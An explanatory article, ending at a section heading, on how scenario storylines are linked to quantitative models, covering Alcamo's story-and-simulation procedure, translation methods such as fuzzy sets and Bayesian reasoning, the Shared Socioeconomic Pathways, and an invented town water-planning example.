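# Linking Scenario Stories to Quantitative Models, from Environmental Assessment to AI Forecasts

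## What does it mean to link a story to a model?

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, in words, numbers or both. Governments, companies and researchers use scenarios when a decision depends on conditions decades away that nobody can predict, such as a region's water supply in 2040 or the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2100. Many scenarios have two parts. The written part, or storyline, covers the actors, the causes and the order of events. The numerical part comes from a model, a simplified version of a system, written in equations or code, that calculates results from starting assumptions. Linking a story to a model means making the two parts describe the same future and, in the better cases, using each to correct the other.

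Researchers began linking stories to models fairly late. *Global Scenarios in Historical Perspective* (Raskin, Monks and colleagues, 2005), a chapter of the worldwide Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, traced professional scenario work to the war games of the early cold war. It found that global studies before about 1995 fell into two largely separate streams, computer simulation and narrative. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a simulation of population and resources to argue that existing trends would lead to major crises. Herman Kahn and his co-authors replied in 1976 with an optimistic narrative of the next 200 years.

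By 2000, narrative scenarios and modelling had begun to merge. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, presented scenarios as a tool for joining narratives to formal models. Six modelling groups worked through each family of storylines and produced a wide range of numbers for each storyline. Linking a story to a model therefore involves choosing numbers that the story does not determine.

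### The vocabulary

Writers and modellers use the word "scenario" differently, which causes confusion. *The future of social-ecological systems at the crossroads of quantitative and qualitative methods* (Jahel, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven projects that combined written futures with models, mostly of farming and land use. For people who write futures, a scenario is a coherent account of how events may unfold, with explicit assumptions. For modellers, it is one configuration of the model, with a particular set of parameter values, input data and active modules. Changing a single number therefore creates a new scenario for the modeller but not for the writer. "Run" is a clearer word for the modeller's sense. The two groups also use "uncertainty" differently. Writers mean limited knowledge of the future, while modellers mean a margin around a calculated value, typically at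 95 per cent probability.

A driver is a quantity that modellers feed into a model and that affects its results, such as population, income or, in scenarios about artificial intelligence, the output of computer chips. Raskin and colleagues arrange the causes of environmental change in three layers. The first contains direct pressures such as pollution and resource extraction. Behind it are population, the economy and technology, and behind those are the values, interests and power that shape everything else. Models mostly represent the first two layers, and the third usually has to be described in words.

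A quantity is exogenous if the modeller sets it from outside the model, and endogenous if the model calculates it. Jahel and colleagues give diets as an example of a quantity that can be either. Economic models usually calculate diets from food prices and incomes. In a land-use model from one of their eleven projects, the modeller sets diets directly and can assume that people eat very differently. This makes it easy to work out how such a change would affect the land, but not how it could come about, because the model takes the change as an input.

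### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast comes with a degree of confidence, ideally a probability. Scenario writers work out what would follow if certain things happened, and they need not say how likely those things are. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, the glossary of the panel's 2022 report on cutting emissions, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". It uses "projection" for a possible path of a quantity, often computed with a model, based on assumptions that may or may not come true.

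Raskin and colleagues accept quantitative forecasting only where people can describe the system's present state well, the rules of change are known and constant, and algorithms can represent those rules. They think all of these conditions fail for a society and its environment over fifty years, so they don't rely on forecasting alone. One reason is ignorance, and another is surprise, since complex systems can shift their structure without warning. The third is volition, since the future depends on choices that people have not yet made. People who read a scenario may also act differently because of it, so the scenario can become one of the causes of the future it describes.

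Authors can attach probabilities to a scenario's numbers, and some writers on AI do. The scenario is then also a forecast, and readers can fairly judge it as one.

### What words can carry and what numbers can carry

Stories can describe things that have no unit of measurement, such as the values, behaviour and institutions that Raskin and colleagues mention. A writer can easily describe a farmers' union refusing a new water tariff, but the refusal would be hard to compute. Stories can also describe breaks from past patterns more easily than models can. Jahel and colleagues explain that a model can easily represent a break that only changes the value of a parameter, but a break in the structure of the system may force the modellers to rebuild the model. One written scenario for the French island of Réunion imagined disruptions to transport, but the project's existing model had no transport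 sector, so the simulation left them out.

*Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions* (2023), a paper on energy planning, notes that storylines are open to a broad public and can include "soft" aspects that energy models handle badly. It also notes that storylines can lean towards the interests of the dominant stakeholders, that the process of collecting them is somewhat opaque, and that some prove infeasible once anyone does the calculation. Storylines are also vague. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) points out that even the word "region" in a storyline can mean a group of countries, one nation or a district, and that local versions of the story then diverge.

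Models check that land, water and labour add up, so a plan that uses the same hectare twice visibly fails. In northern Laos, villagers and officials planned land use with role-playing games and three-dimensional maps, and a model estimated how much labour each plan would require, which restrained some of the bolder ideas. Models can also follow feedback, where an effect acts back on its own cause, through more rounds than most people can manage in their heads, and they let people compare scenarios. On the Valensole plateau in France, farmers and other local actors wrote opposing scenarios, and the modellers ran both through one simulator with the same indicators. Jahel and colleagues credit that step with putting the two groups on an equal footing.

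Linking a story to a model tends to leave out whatever the equations don't cover. One global land-use project omitted agroecology (farming that relies on ecological processes more than on chemical inputs), largely because those processes are hard to represent and conventional farming has better data. Jahel and colleagues, citing several earlier authors, also warn that numbers can make the future look less uncertain than it is.

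### Three ways of linking

In story-first linking, the writers finish a storyline and the modellers then choose inputs to match it. The story can shape the model more if the model doesn't exist yet. The Stockholm Environment Institute notes that global studies usually start with existing models, so the modellers have to match those models' assumptions to the storyline. In smaller studies, there is often no model until the story is written, so the modellers can build one around the quantities that matter in the story. Larger studies seem to me to do this too rarely.

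Model-first linking reverses the order. Modellers produce runs, and somebody then writes a story about a world in which a given run would make sense. Roman, Kwakkel and colleagues (2025), in *A “Scope, Simulation and Story” approach to identify future spatial development scenarios*, did this for the canton of Zurich in 2050. They object to the usual story-first device, a two-by-two grid built on two drivers, because the choice of axes is hard to justify and the boundaries between scenarios are hard to define. Their land-use simulations supplied the boundaries instead. Starting with the model can make the stories narrow. In Tuy province in Burkina Faso, a single modeller built the simulations, and the resulting stories imagined breaks with the past only in population and type of farming, the two drivers in the model.

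In joint revision, writers and modellers each change their part in response to the other. The best-known form is story-and-simulation, a ten-step procedure that alternates between storylines and model runs. Alcamo set it out for the European Environment Agency in 2001 in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments*. Jahel and colleagues note that limited time and money often mean only one round is done. A single round is hard to distinguish from story-first linking.

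Jahel and colleagues also have a category for projects in which writers and modellers work in parallel and bring the story and model together at the end. In one of these, a study of world land use and food security to 2050, information passed only from the writers to the modellers. Working in parallel made little difference there, because the modellers could not correct the story.

### A town's water plan

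An invented example illustrates the differences. A town of 20,000 people shares a river with 1,000 hectares of irrigated farmland. The council asks residents to describe the town they want in 2040, and they write a storyline called "thriving farms". In it, irrigated land grows to 1,600 hectares, food businesses open, and the population reaches 30,000.

The council's engineer has a model with one equation:

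W = A × q + P × c

W is the water that the town and its farms take from the river in a year, A is the irrigated area, q is the water used per hectare, P is the population and c is the water used per person. The engineer sets q at 6,000 cubic metres and c at 150 litres a day, or about 55 cubic metres a year. In a dry year people can take up to 9 million cubic metres without damaging the river. A, q, P and c are exogenous, and only W is endogenous.

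| Case | Irrigated land (ha) | Water per ha (m³) | Farm use (million m³) | Town use (million m³) | Total (million m³) | Against the limit of 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 1.9 spare |
| Storyline, 2040 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 2.2 short |
| Storyline with drip irrigation | 1,600 | 4,800 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 9.3 | 0.3 short |
| Drip irrigation, saved water spread over more land | 2,000 | 4,800 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 2.2 short |

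The residents learn that the river can't supply enough water for the future they described. Somebody proposes drip irrigation, which the engineer estimates would save a fifth of the water on each hectare, but the plan still needs slightly more water than there is. The largest area the river can irrigate is about 1,530 hectares. The residents now have to decide what they meant by "thriving". If they meant more land under crops, there isn't enough water. If they meant farms that earn enough for the next generation to stay, a smaller area with more valuable crops might do, and the storyline needs a new paragraph about who chooses the crops and who gives up water in a dry year.

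The engineer also learns from a farmer at the meeting, who says that nobody who saves water leaves it in the river, because they use it to plant another field. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the extra field wipes out the saving. The engineer had treated irrigated area, A, as exogenous, but by the farmer's account it depends on how much water is left over. So either A has to become endogenous or the storyline needs an institution that caps it. Another resident asks about wells, which the model leaves out.

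With a story-first link and no second round, the council would have received a storyline and a table showing a shortage, and might have published both. A model-first link would have started from runs with different areas and irrigation methods, which would have revealed the limit sooner. The wells and the argument over a cap would probably never have come up.

Something similar happened in the Niayes, a coastal zone near Dakar in Senegal. CIRAD's *Exploring and quantifying plausible futures for the Niayes region in Senegal*, a project page from the French centre for agricultural research in developing countries, reports that the region's market gardens meet more than half of the country's demand for fruit and vegetables. AFD's *Utiliser le futur pour définir aujourd’hui la gestion durable des territoires ruraux* (2022), a policy brief from the French development agency, reports that the irrigated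 area doubled between 2006 and 2014 and that the water table has dropped by about seven metres in fifty years. About fifteen experts spent ten days writing six scenarios for 2040, and researchers then built a spatial model to quantify them. In the agroecology scenario, the experts assumed that groundwater would hold steady. In the simulations it did not, even with the most water-efficient practices, because the cropped area kept expanding.

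### Two questions to ask of any pairing

Linking a story to a model is useful only if it changes the story, the inputs, the model or the advice. It did so in the Niayes, where people were promoting drip irrigation and the reuse of wastewater. The AFD brief concludes that such techniques may not be enough, and questions whether irrigated farming is the right activity to expand where water will be scarce. The project made only one pass from story to model, so this finding seems to have changed the advice more than the story.

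Readers may not know what the model contributed. The council's figure of 1,530 hectares depends on numbers the engineer entered, though it can look like a discovery about the river. Lowering the dry-year limit from 9 million to 8.5 million cubic metres reduces the figure to about 1,430. In the Niayes, Jahel and colleagues found that civil society groups welcomed numerical indicators partly because numbers would carry authority in their dealings with the state. The quantified part also came last and dominated what the project told the public, at the expense of assumptions that nobody could quantify.

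Sometimes a number in a story does not come from a model. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) describes a method for exploring policy futures through simulated scenarios. In one scenario, groundwater clean-up goes "40% better than RIVM models" (RIVM is the Dutch public health and environment institute). Although the figure includes a percentage and a named benchmark, the paper cautions that it is a scenario assumption, not a quantitative prediction.

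## How does the story-and-simulation procedure work?

Before he wrote down the procedure, Joseph Alcamo, an environmental scientist at the University of Kassel in Germany, helped produce two large sets of scenarios that combined stories and models. He sat on the panel for the World Water Vision, a set of scenarios of the world's fresh water in 2025, and was one of 28 lead authors on the IPCC's emissions scenarios. His 2001 report for the European Environment Agency compared these two exercises with three others and proposed ten steps for combining storylines with model runs. *The SAS Approach* (Alcamo 2008), a chapter in a book on environmental scenarios, added examples from two newer assessments and discussed the drawbacks of the procedure, which it called "story and simulation" (SAS).

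The main argument for combining storylines with model results was that they serve different audiences. Some members of the water panel wanted storylines because the scenarios had to reach a large public and reflect many opinions. Others wanted model results because scientists and engineers would expect numbers. The panel used both, which also gave it a way to check the storylines.

### The ten steps

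The procedure divides the work among three groups. A small scenario team coordinates everything. A larger scenario panel, which can include stakeholders (people with an interest in the outcome) and outside experts, is responsible for the storylines. A modelling team runs the models.

1. The organisers set up the scenario team and the scenario panel.
2. The scenario team proposes goals and an outline for the scenarios.
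3. The panel revises the outline and writes a rough first version of the storylines, the "zero-order draft".
4. The modellers, working with the scenario team, give the drivers in the draft numerical values.
5. The modellers run their models on those values and calculate results such as water use or emissions.
6. The modellers report to the panel, which revises the storylines.
7. The groups repeat steps 4 to 6 until they accept both the storylines and the numbers.
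8. The scenario team sends the draft scenarios out for general review.
9. The team and the panel revise the scenarios in response to the comments.
10. The team publishes the final scenarios.

Step 4 depends on who is on the scenario team. In *The best of both worlds*, a doctoral thesis that reviewed 18 combined scenario studies, Kosow (2016) reports that Alcamo wants the team to include people who know which numbers the models need and which numbers can be supplied. Alcamo also gives decision-makers an explicit role in the review at step 8.

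The loop in step 7 stops when the participants are satisfied, which may be after one round if they have run out of money or if neither group has noticed a contradiction. The steps also allow more correction of the storylines than of the model. After the modellers report, the panel rewrites the storylines and the modellers set new input values, but no step asks the modellers to change their equations. In the invented town, for example, a group that followed the ten steps literally could raise the figure for irrigated land, but no step would lead it to make that figure depend on the water saved.

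Other researchers divide the process differently, and some doubt that it needs a loop. In Petra Döll's seven-step version, which Kosow describes, participants choose the indicators before anyone writes a storyline, because the available models limit which ones can be calculated. Evelina Trutnevyte and her colleagues, who worked with Swiss communities' existing visions, prefer to develop the qualitative and quantitative parts independently. One vision can then have several numerical interpretations, and neither part restricts the other from the start.

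### A complete run

The World Water Vision followed the whole sequence. Its scenario panel of 17 technical experts and stakeholders wrote a zero-order draft. The participants used their best judgement to turn the draft into values for the drivers, then updated the storylines after seeing the model results. They repeated the whole cycle twice. The organisers put the scenarios on a website, discussed them at regional meetings around the world and used the comments in the final storylines.

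An excerpt from the "business as usual" storyline, which Alcamo reprints, shows how the story and the simulation fit together. Irrigated land grows by only 5 to 10 per cent worldwide between 1995 and 2025, because investment is short and protests make most large dams controversial. A modeller can enter the percentage as a driver. The equations leave out the protests, but the protests explain why the percentage is low, so a reader who expects weaker protests knows to question it. Modellers then used the model runs to test whether the assumptions about population and the economy were consistent with the water use described in the storylines.

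The panel produced two other scenarios, one in which people trust markets and new technology and one in which they change their values and commit to avoiding a water crisis. Alcamo, who was a member of the panel, thinks that combining stories with numbers helped the exercise raise public awareness.

### How later assessments departed from it

Kosow found that each of the four global exercises on which Alcamo based the procedure differed from the ideal version. The table compares the World Water Vision with four later exercises.

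| Exercise | Horizon | Storylines | Models | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Water Vision (2000) | 2025 | 3 | Models of water use and availability | Full cycle, repeated twice |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment (2005) | 2050 | 4 | Existing global models with new links between them | Participants' accounts conflict |
| Global Environment Outlook 4 (2007) | 2050 | 4 | Existing global models | Planned, then dropped |
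| PRELUDE (Europe, 2000s) | 2035 | 5 | A land-use model | Storylines first, then simulation |
| GLOWA Jordan River (2000s) | 2050 | 4 | Scientific models of the region | Iterative, with no published count in the 2011 summary |

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a worldwide study of ecosystems and what people gain from them, had four storylines. They differed in whether the world became more or less interconnected and whether people managed the environment before or after problems appeared. In "TechnoGarden", for example, a connected world uses technology to manage ecosystems before problems appear. The modellers linked existing models, including IMAGE for land and climate, IMPACT for food and WaterGAP for water.

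Accounts differ on how well the storylines and models worked together. Kosow classes the assessment as iterative, with feedback between the two, and cites Alcamo's report that the participants put equal time and effort into each. Gerald Nelson, who took part in the assessment, recalled at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Lessons from Experience* that the group strongly favoured storylines and was sceptical of quantitative models, and that the modelling was decoupled from the writing. The models had never exchanged data before. Participants used the same words in different senses, and some of these misunderstandings went unnoticed for years. According to Nelson, talking was easy, writing the scenarios was harder and putting numbers on them was harder still.

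Both accounts could be true. Two groups that work apart for months and exchange results at meetings are iterating, but they may still feel that the work is decoupled. Nelson's account comes from a short summary of a talk, but the misunderstandings he describes matter because a panel can't properly correct a number if its members misread the variable's name.

Nakićenović, McGlade and colleagues, who took part in the assessment, write in *Lessons Learned for Scenario Analysis* that the models could not explore thresholds, the points beyond which an ecosystem changes abruptly, or path-dependence, where early choices close off later ones. They refer readers to the storylines, which covered both. At step 6, the models could therefore correct only the parts of the storylines that they also represented, such as land use, and more rounds would not have removed this limit.

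UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, published Global Environment Outlook 4 in 2007. Its four scenarios put markets, policy, security or sustainability first. According to Kosow, the storylines led the process, and the writers and modellers worked in parallel. The organisers had planned to revise both parts in rounds but dropped the plan when they ran short of resources. The numbers supported the narratives, but neither part was revised in response to the other. This is the clearest case of the loop failing for practical reasons, since the people involved knew the procedure and Alcamo himself worked on the scenarios.

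In Alcamo's version, the scenario team proposes the outline of the stories, but PRELUDE, a European Environment Agency project on land use, gave a group of stakeholders full responsibility for the narratives. "Your vision or my model?", a paper on the project by Axel Volkery and colleagues, argues that stakeholders could then write without thinking about gaps in the models or data, and still benefit from the consistency check afterwards. It advises organisers to settle the roles of stakeholders and modellers before starting. Kosow classes PRELUDE as consecutive, meaning that the model evaluated finished storylines. PRELUDE gave stakeholders more freedom than the standard procedure does, but the modelling had fewer chances to change what they wrote.

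The GLOWA Jordan River project used the procedure in a region where the parties disagree about water. *The Story- and Simulation approach* (Onigkeit, Alcamo and Luebkert-Alcamo, 2011) describes a panel of Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian members from water agencies, ministries and non-governmental organisations. The panel chose economic development and the extent to which the parties share the region's water as the two most important drivers. Combining the extremes of each produced four storylines. In "Poverty & Peace", the economy is in recession but the parties share water. In "Modest Hopes", they divide it unilaterally, and the economy still grows because foreign donors invest heavily to keep the political situation from getting worse. A hydrological model can calculate the water shortage in each storyline, but it can't explain why the donors invest.

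The panel then used the four storylines as a background for developing water strategies, a second stage that goes beyond Alcamo's ten steps. Getting officials from all three sides to write the same set of futures may have been as valuable as the numbers. Onigkeit and colleagues judge the method partly by the dialogue between scientists and stakeholders.

### Cost, reproducibility and conversion

The procedure is slow and expensive. The projects in Kosow's review took at least two years and sometimes five or more, and many needed more money than their organisers had planned. Staff time, workshops and the waiting between rounds account for most of the cost. Volkery and his colleagues estimate that a complex issue can take two or three rounds before the participants agree on the storylines and how to express them as model inputs. The project also needs a suitable model and people who can run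 it, which is why most of the 18 studies used existing models.

Alcamo's second complaint is the reproducibility problem. Storyline writers seldom state all their assumptions, so an outsider can't reconstruct how they got from the evidence to the story, and critics call the result unscientific. Alcamo suggests drawing each storyline as a diagram of causes and effects, from which someone else could rebuild its basic content, but he admits that such diagrams quickly become complicated.

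In his view, models do better here because a trained reader can inspect their equations and inputs. Kosow is less sure, citing work by Jeroen van der Sluijs, who found that even public models contain hundreds of implicit assumptions, many only partly documented. Combining stories with models may make the problem worse, since each round adds decisions to record. A project could keep a log of what changed in every round and why, which would also show whether repeating the rounds made a difference.

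Alcamo also calls the conversion problem, the difficulty of turning words into numbers, "one of the weakest links in the SAS procedure". Some formal techniques help, but all of them rely on expert judgement at some point. The fit between story and model can also be poor from the start. For example, an econometric model estimates its equations from past data, so it is hard to link to a storyline about a society that has broken with its past.

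Other critics think the modellers usually dominate the process. Edward Parson, whom Kosow quotes, found that in scenarios of global change the narratives faded as the work went on, even where the project had started with them. He blames the review process, because large assessments undergo something close to scientific peer review and scenarios that look scientific are safer to submit. One of Kosow's interviewees described a typical first meeting, in which the modellers answer "No problem" when the scenario group asks for population growth and economics, but "Go away!" when it asks for governance.

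### Later use and criticism

The procedure spread anyway. Mallampalli (2016) called it the most common way to couple qualitative and quantitative scenarios, and Pedde, Kok and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging uncertainty concepts across narratives and simulations in environmental scenarios*, described it as mainstream. They also noted that researchers had worked mostly on reproducibility, by building models with stakeholders, and that conversion urgently needed more study.

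The procedure's popularity doesn't show that people follow all of it. Few of the 18 studies in Kosow's thesis are clear examples of repeated revision. It is probably safer to read "story-and-simulation" in a report's methods section as a claim about who did what, and to look separately for evidence that the modellers' results changed the story.

By 2025 some researchers were questioning the order of the steps, among them Roman and colleagues, who ran their simulations first in Zurich. Their objection to two-driver grids applies to GLOWA, whose four scenarios come from such a grid. A panel that starts by choosing two drivers has made the most important decision by step 3, before any model runs can test it.

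*Anticipating futures*, a 2025 article by Townend, Baden and 18 other researchers at the University of Southampton, puts more weight on the stories, treating them as fundamental to planning under uncertainty. It discusses history, fiction and games alongside modelling. This emphasis runs against the tendency Parson described, in which the story becomes less prominent as the numbers improve.

New tools also make it easier to skip the middle steps of the procedure. In Alcamo's terms, the 40 per cent figure in the 2026 groundwater scenario from *Agentic World Analysis* is a number from step 4 that went into the final story without going through steps 5 and 6.

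## How are the words of a story turned into numbers?

A storyline can describe "a strong increase in irrigated land", but a model needs a figure such as 1,600 hectares. Someone chooses that figure in step 4 of story-and-simulation, which Alcamo counted among the procedure's weakest points. Often a modeller does it alone, reading the story and adjusting published projections until they seem to fit. *Methods for translating narrative scenarios into quantitative assessments of land use change* (Mallampalli, Mavrommati and colleagues, 2016) compares this practice with nine alternatives.

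### Ten translation methods

| Method | What stakeholders or experts do | What modellers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Usually nothing | Adapt published projections to the storyline | Leans heavily on existing data and models |
| Surveys and interviews | Give their own estimates | Write the questions and combine the answers | Interviews take a lot of time |
| Fuzzy sets | Say what range of numbers a phrase covers | Merge the ranges and reduce them to a model input | Covers only drivers that have a number |
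| Pairwise comparison | Compare the strength of a driver in two storylines at a time | Choose the scale, check the answers and calculate weights | The scale rests on judgement |
| Bayesian reasoning | Judge how well each possible value fits the storyline | Set starting probabilities, usually from past data | Participants need some grasp of probability |
| Bayesian network | Help draw a diagram of influences and estimate probabilities | Build and run the network | Can't represent feedback |
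| System dynamics | Help draw loops of cause and effect | Turn the loops into equations and find data | Accuracy is often impossible to check |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Draw causes and put a weight on each arrow | Run the map and rescale its output | Output is only partly numerical |
| Agent-based model | Describe who makes decisions and how | Write rules for each type of actor | Needs detailed data that may not exist |
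| Role-playing game | Play farmers, officials or other actors | Design the game and record the decisions | Players may aim for an interesting game |

Literature review, surveys, fuzzy sets, pairwise comparison and Bayesian reasoning supply input values for a separately built model. The other methods can turn the story itself into a model. In the Minnesota 2050 project, researchers picked out the variables and links in written scenarios, drew them as a diagram of energy demand, fuel and land use, and took the diagram back to stakeholders for comment. Mallampalli and colleagues recommend agent-based models and games where the future depends on many individual landowners. They think relying on the literature alone, which is more common, may often be the wrong choice.

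Pairwise comparison includes a consistency check that the other methods lack. If an expert says that irrigation grows twice as strongly in storyline A as in B, and twice as strongly in B as in C, the expert should also say that it grows four times as strongly in A as in C. Any other answer suggests that the expert made a mistake or that the storylines are vague. Consistent answers give weights in the ratio 4:2:1, but somebody still has to decide how many hectares the largest weight represents.

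Bayesian reasoning starts from what people would expect without the storyline. It uses the rule

P(z | S) ∝ P(S | z) × P(z)

where z is a possible value of the driver, S is the storyline, P(z) is the starting probability of that value and P(S | z) measures how well the storyline fits it. Take three possible values for the growth of irrigated land in the invented town: 0, 20 and 60 per cent. From past data, the engineer gives them starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The residents judge that their "thriving farms" story fits the three values at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair and rescaling gives about 0.15, 0.59 and 0.26, and the average growth is about 28 per cent. The residents thought 60 per cent fitted their story best, but the past pulled the result down. That restrains wishful stories but, as with econometric models, it suits a break with the past badly.

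Projects can also combine methods. In PRELUDE, the European land-use project, stakeholders drew diagrams of the drivers and judged how much each would change. These judgements were then converted into numbers using existing scenarios and past data.

Modellers can translate stories into numbers carefully. Yahara 2070, a set of scenarios for a watershed in Wisconsin, had four storylines with specific droughts, storms and changes in diet. *A method to bridge scenario narratives and biophysical models*, a Water Sustainability and Climate research brief from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, describes how the team generated 234 twenty-year stretches of climate data and picked those that best matched each story. The team estimated changes in land use and fertiliser from the events in the stories, and asked the writer when a story lacked a detail the modellers needed. An outsider can follow these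 steps, although the estimates depend on how the researchers read the stories.

### Fuzzy sets, step by step

People who can describe a future in detail often refuse to put numbers on it. In *From story to science* (2014), an article from the Austrian research institute IIASA, Kasper Kok of Wageningen University recalled a typical reply: "How am I supposed to know? You're the expert." Kok led the stakeholder work in a European project on climate and fresh water. That project used fuzzy sets to get around the problem.

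Unlike an ordinary set, a fuzzy set can contain a number to any degree between 0 and 1, so 30 per cent growth can be partly "slight" and partly "strong". Stakeholders therefore only have to give the range of numbers that a phrase covers for them, and the ranges may overlap.

Suppose the town's residents had written only that irrigated land would see "a strong increase" by 2040. The engineer asks five of them what percentage they would mean by "a strong increase" and by "a slight increase".

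| Resident | "Slight increase" | "Strong increase" |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 10–25 | 40–60 |
| Hydrologist | 5–10 | 20–30 |
| Mayor | 5–20 | 30–50 |
| Shopkeeper | 5–15 | 25–40 |
| Teacher | 10–40 | 50–120 |

The engineer then combines the answers into a membership function, a curve that gives the degree to which each number belongs to the phrase. A simple version is a triangle. Membership is 0 at the lowest number anyone gave, rises to 1 at the median, and falls to 0 at the highest. For "strong increase" these points are 20, 40 and 120, and for "slight increase" they are 5, 10 and 40. The triangles overlap between 20 and 40, so growth of 30 per cent belongs to "slight increase" to degree 0.33 and to "strong increase" to degree 0.5.

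Most models need a single number, so the engineer has to "defuzzify" the curve. One common rule takes its centre of gravity, which for a triangle is the average of the three points:

(20 + 40 + 120) / 3 = 60 per cent

The same rule gives about 18 per cent for "slight increase", but the engineer enters 60 per cent, or 1,600 hectares, the area that left the town slightly short of water even with drip irrigation.

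The result depends heavily on the teacher's answer. If the teacher's upper figure had been 60 instead of 120, with the residents' words and the other four answers unchanged, the centre of gravity would have been 40 per cent, or 1,400 hectares, and the town would have had about 0.6 million cubic metres to spare. Using the median would also have given 40 per cent.

IMPRESSIONS, an EU-funded climate project, applied this procedure to Europe as a whole, Scotland, Central Asia, the Iberian river basins and Hungary. For Europe, scientists took the place of the stakeholders. From the ranges they gave for changes in food imports since 2010, a "high increase" was set at 88 per cent, a "low increase" at 22 per cent and a "high decrease" at −63 per cent. In one storyline they expected a low increase by both 2025 and 2055, then a high decrease by 2100, so the modellers entered 22, 22 and −63 per cent.

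The project also showed limits of the method. Workshops had time to quantify only three or four drivers, and the modellers handled the rest with looser guidance. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10, but the ratings had no obvious relation to how reasonable their numbers were. In Central Asia, the stakeholders' ranges produced extreme economic growth. The researchers offered them the models' own trends instead, but the stakeholders kept their numbers, so the team had to cap growth at the maximum the models could represent.

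Fuzzy sets make it easy to trace how a phrase became a number, but they don't show that the number is plausible. Jan Sendzimir, who worked on the freshwater project with Kok, told IIASA that in many cases "we are modeling people's perceptions". He thought that better understanding how those perceptions differ would alone help people make decisions.

### What changed between rounds

Two European projects tried the method over several rounds. In SCENES, which covered fresh water up to 2050 from the Mediterranean to the Caucasus, stakeholders wrote four storylines over three workshops. Bärlund, Flörke and colleagues (2011), in *Bridging the gap between qualitative and quantitative*, describe how participants filled in questionnaires on the direction and size of change in drivers such as population, income and technology. The team collected answers for seven regions and fed them into the water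 model WaterGAP. Total water withdrawals rose by 2050 in the storylines "Economy First" and "Fortress Europe" and fell in "Policy Rules" and "Sustainability Eventually". The stakeholders also steered the team towards a single emissions scenario, an input that modellers usually choose themselves, because climate change triggered social change in all four stories.

CLIMSAVE built a web-based platform that let users explore how climate and social change affect farming, forests, water, coasts and cities. It held three sets of workshops for Europe and three for Scotland. Participants mainly worked on storylines in the first set, then used the platform to explore impacts and ways of adapting in the second and third.

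The researchers found that fuzzy sets quickly produced numbers for the main drivers that matched the words in the stories. However, the values changed a lot between rounds. The researchers concluded that a project needs at least two rounds, and preferably three or more, to make the stories and models consistent. They also thought that using so many techniques in a short time had drawbacks that needed study.

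The match between words and numbers is less impressive than it sounds, since the same people supply both. The shift between rounds is more informative. If the number a group assigns to a "high increase" changes a lot after one more discussion, a project that stops after one questionnaire publishes an early opinion. A second round can show that the values are changing, but it takes a third to show whether they are settling. Two projects are not much evidence for a general rule, though, and stable values might only mean that people are tired of revising them.

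### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers face the same problem on a much larger scale. They use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines of the world up to 2100, as a common basis for studying emissions, climate impacts and policy. The storylines differ mainly in how hard it is to cut emissions and how hard it is to adapt to a changing climate. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how the storylines were turned into numbers.

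| Pathway | The world in the storyline | People living in cities, 2100 | Energy and land models that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainable growth and less inequality | 92% | 6 |
| SSP2 | Past trends roughly continue | 80% | 6 |
| SSP3 | Rival regions, slow growth, weak education | 60% | 5 |
| SSP4 | Deep inequality within and between countries | 92% | 3 |
| SSP5 | Rapid growth powered by fossil fuels | 92% | 4 |

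Large teams of experts wrote the storylines. Groups of five to ten people then expanded them into "input tables", which described factors such as fossil fuel resources, technology and lifestyles in qualitative terms, so that every modelling team would start from the same interpretation.

Demographers translated each pathway's storyline into assumptions about births, deaths, migration and schooling, and made one population projection for each. Girls' education has a strong influence on birth rates in these projections. World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5, and 12.6 billion in SSP3. Three teams of economists separately projected income, each stressing different causes of growth, and the organisers chose one team's figures as the standard set. In those figures, average income in 2100 is close to $140,000 a person in SSP5 and about $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars.

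The same number can represent very different stories. Cities hold 92 per cent of people in both SSP1 and SSP5, but in SSP1 societies want compact cities for their efficient use of resources, while in SSP5 technology and large engineering projects make cities attractive. Anyone who takes only the percentage from the database misses that difference, which matters for energy use.

Six teams then put the standard population and income figures into their own integrated assessment models, which calculate energy, land use and emissions together. Each team turned the shared descriptions of energy and technology into parameters for its own model. For each pathway, the organisers chose one team's result as the "marker" that other researchers should use if they could use only one. They kept the other teams' results as alternative interpretations.

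Models can give very different results for the same story. One example is the carbon price, the charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that would hold warming to about 2 °C, averaged over the century and discounted to present value. Across the marker scenarios, it ranges from about $9 in SSP1 to $25 in SSP5. Within SSP2 alone, the teams' results range from $10 to $110. So changing the model can affect the result more than changing the story, even when every model starts from the same population and income.

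Emissions show a similar overlap. Radiative forcing measures how much extra energy the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre. Without new climate policy, forcing in 2100 is 6.5 to 7.3 across the SSP2 runs and 6.7 to 8.0 across the SSP3 runs, so one team's middle-of-the-road world (SSP2) can warm more than another team's world of regional rivalry (SSP3). Riahi and colleagues warn that a marker is not a median, and the SSP2 marker is at the bottom of its range for both forcing and carbon price.

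The order of the storylines is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Cutting emissions costs less in SSP1 and SSP4 than in SSP3 and SSP5, as the writers intended. None of the models could reach the 2 °C target from SSP3, and one failed to reach it from SSP5. Comparing the marker scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of the story, because a different model produced each one. Some teams made a fairer comparison by running one model on several storylines.

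The spread also doesn't measure the full uncertainty. All six teams were given the same income projection, so the later results leave out the disagreement between the economists. Some pathways had only three or four models, so a narrow range may mean only that few teams tried. Still, a spread across several teams is more than most projects offer. With only one modelling team, readers can't tell how much of a result comes from the story and how much from that team's interpretation.

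### A matrix for European energy

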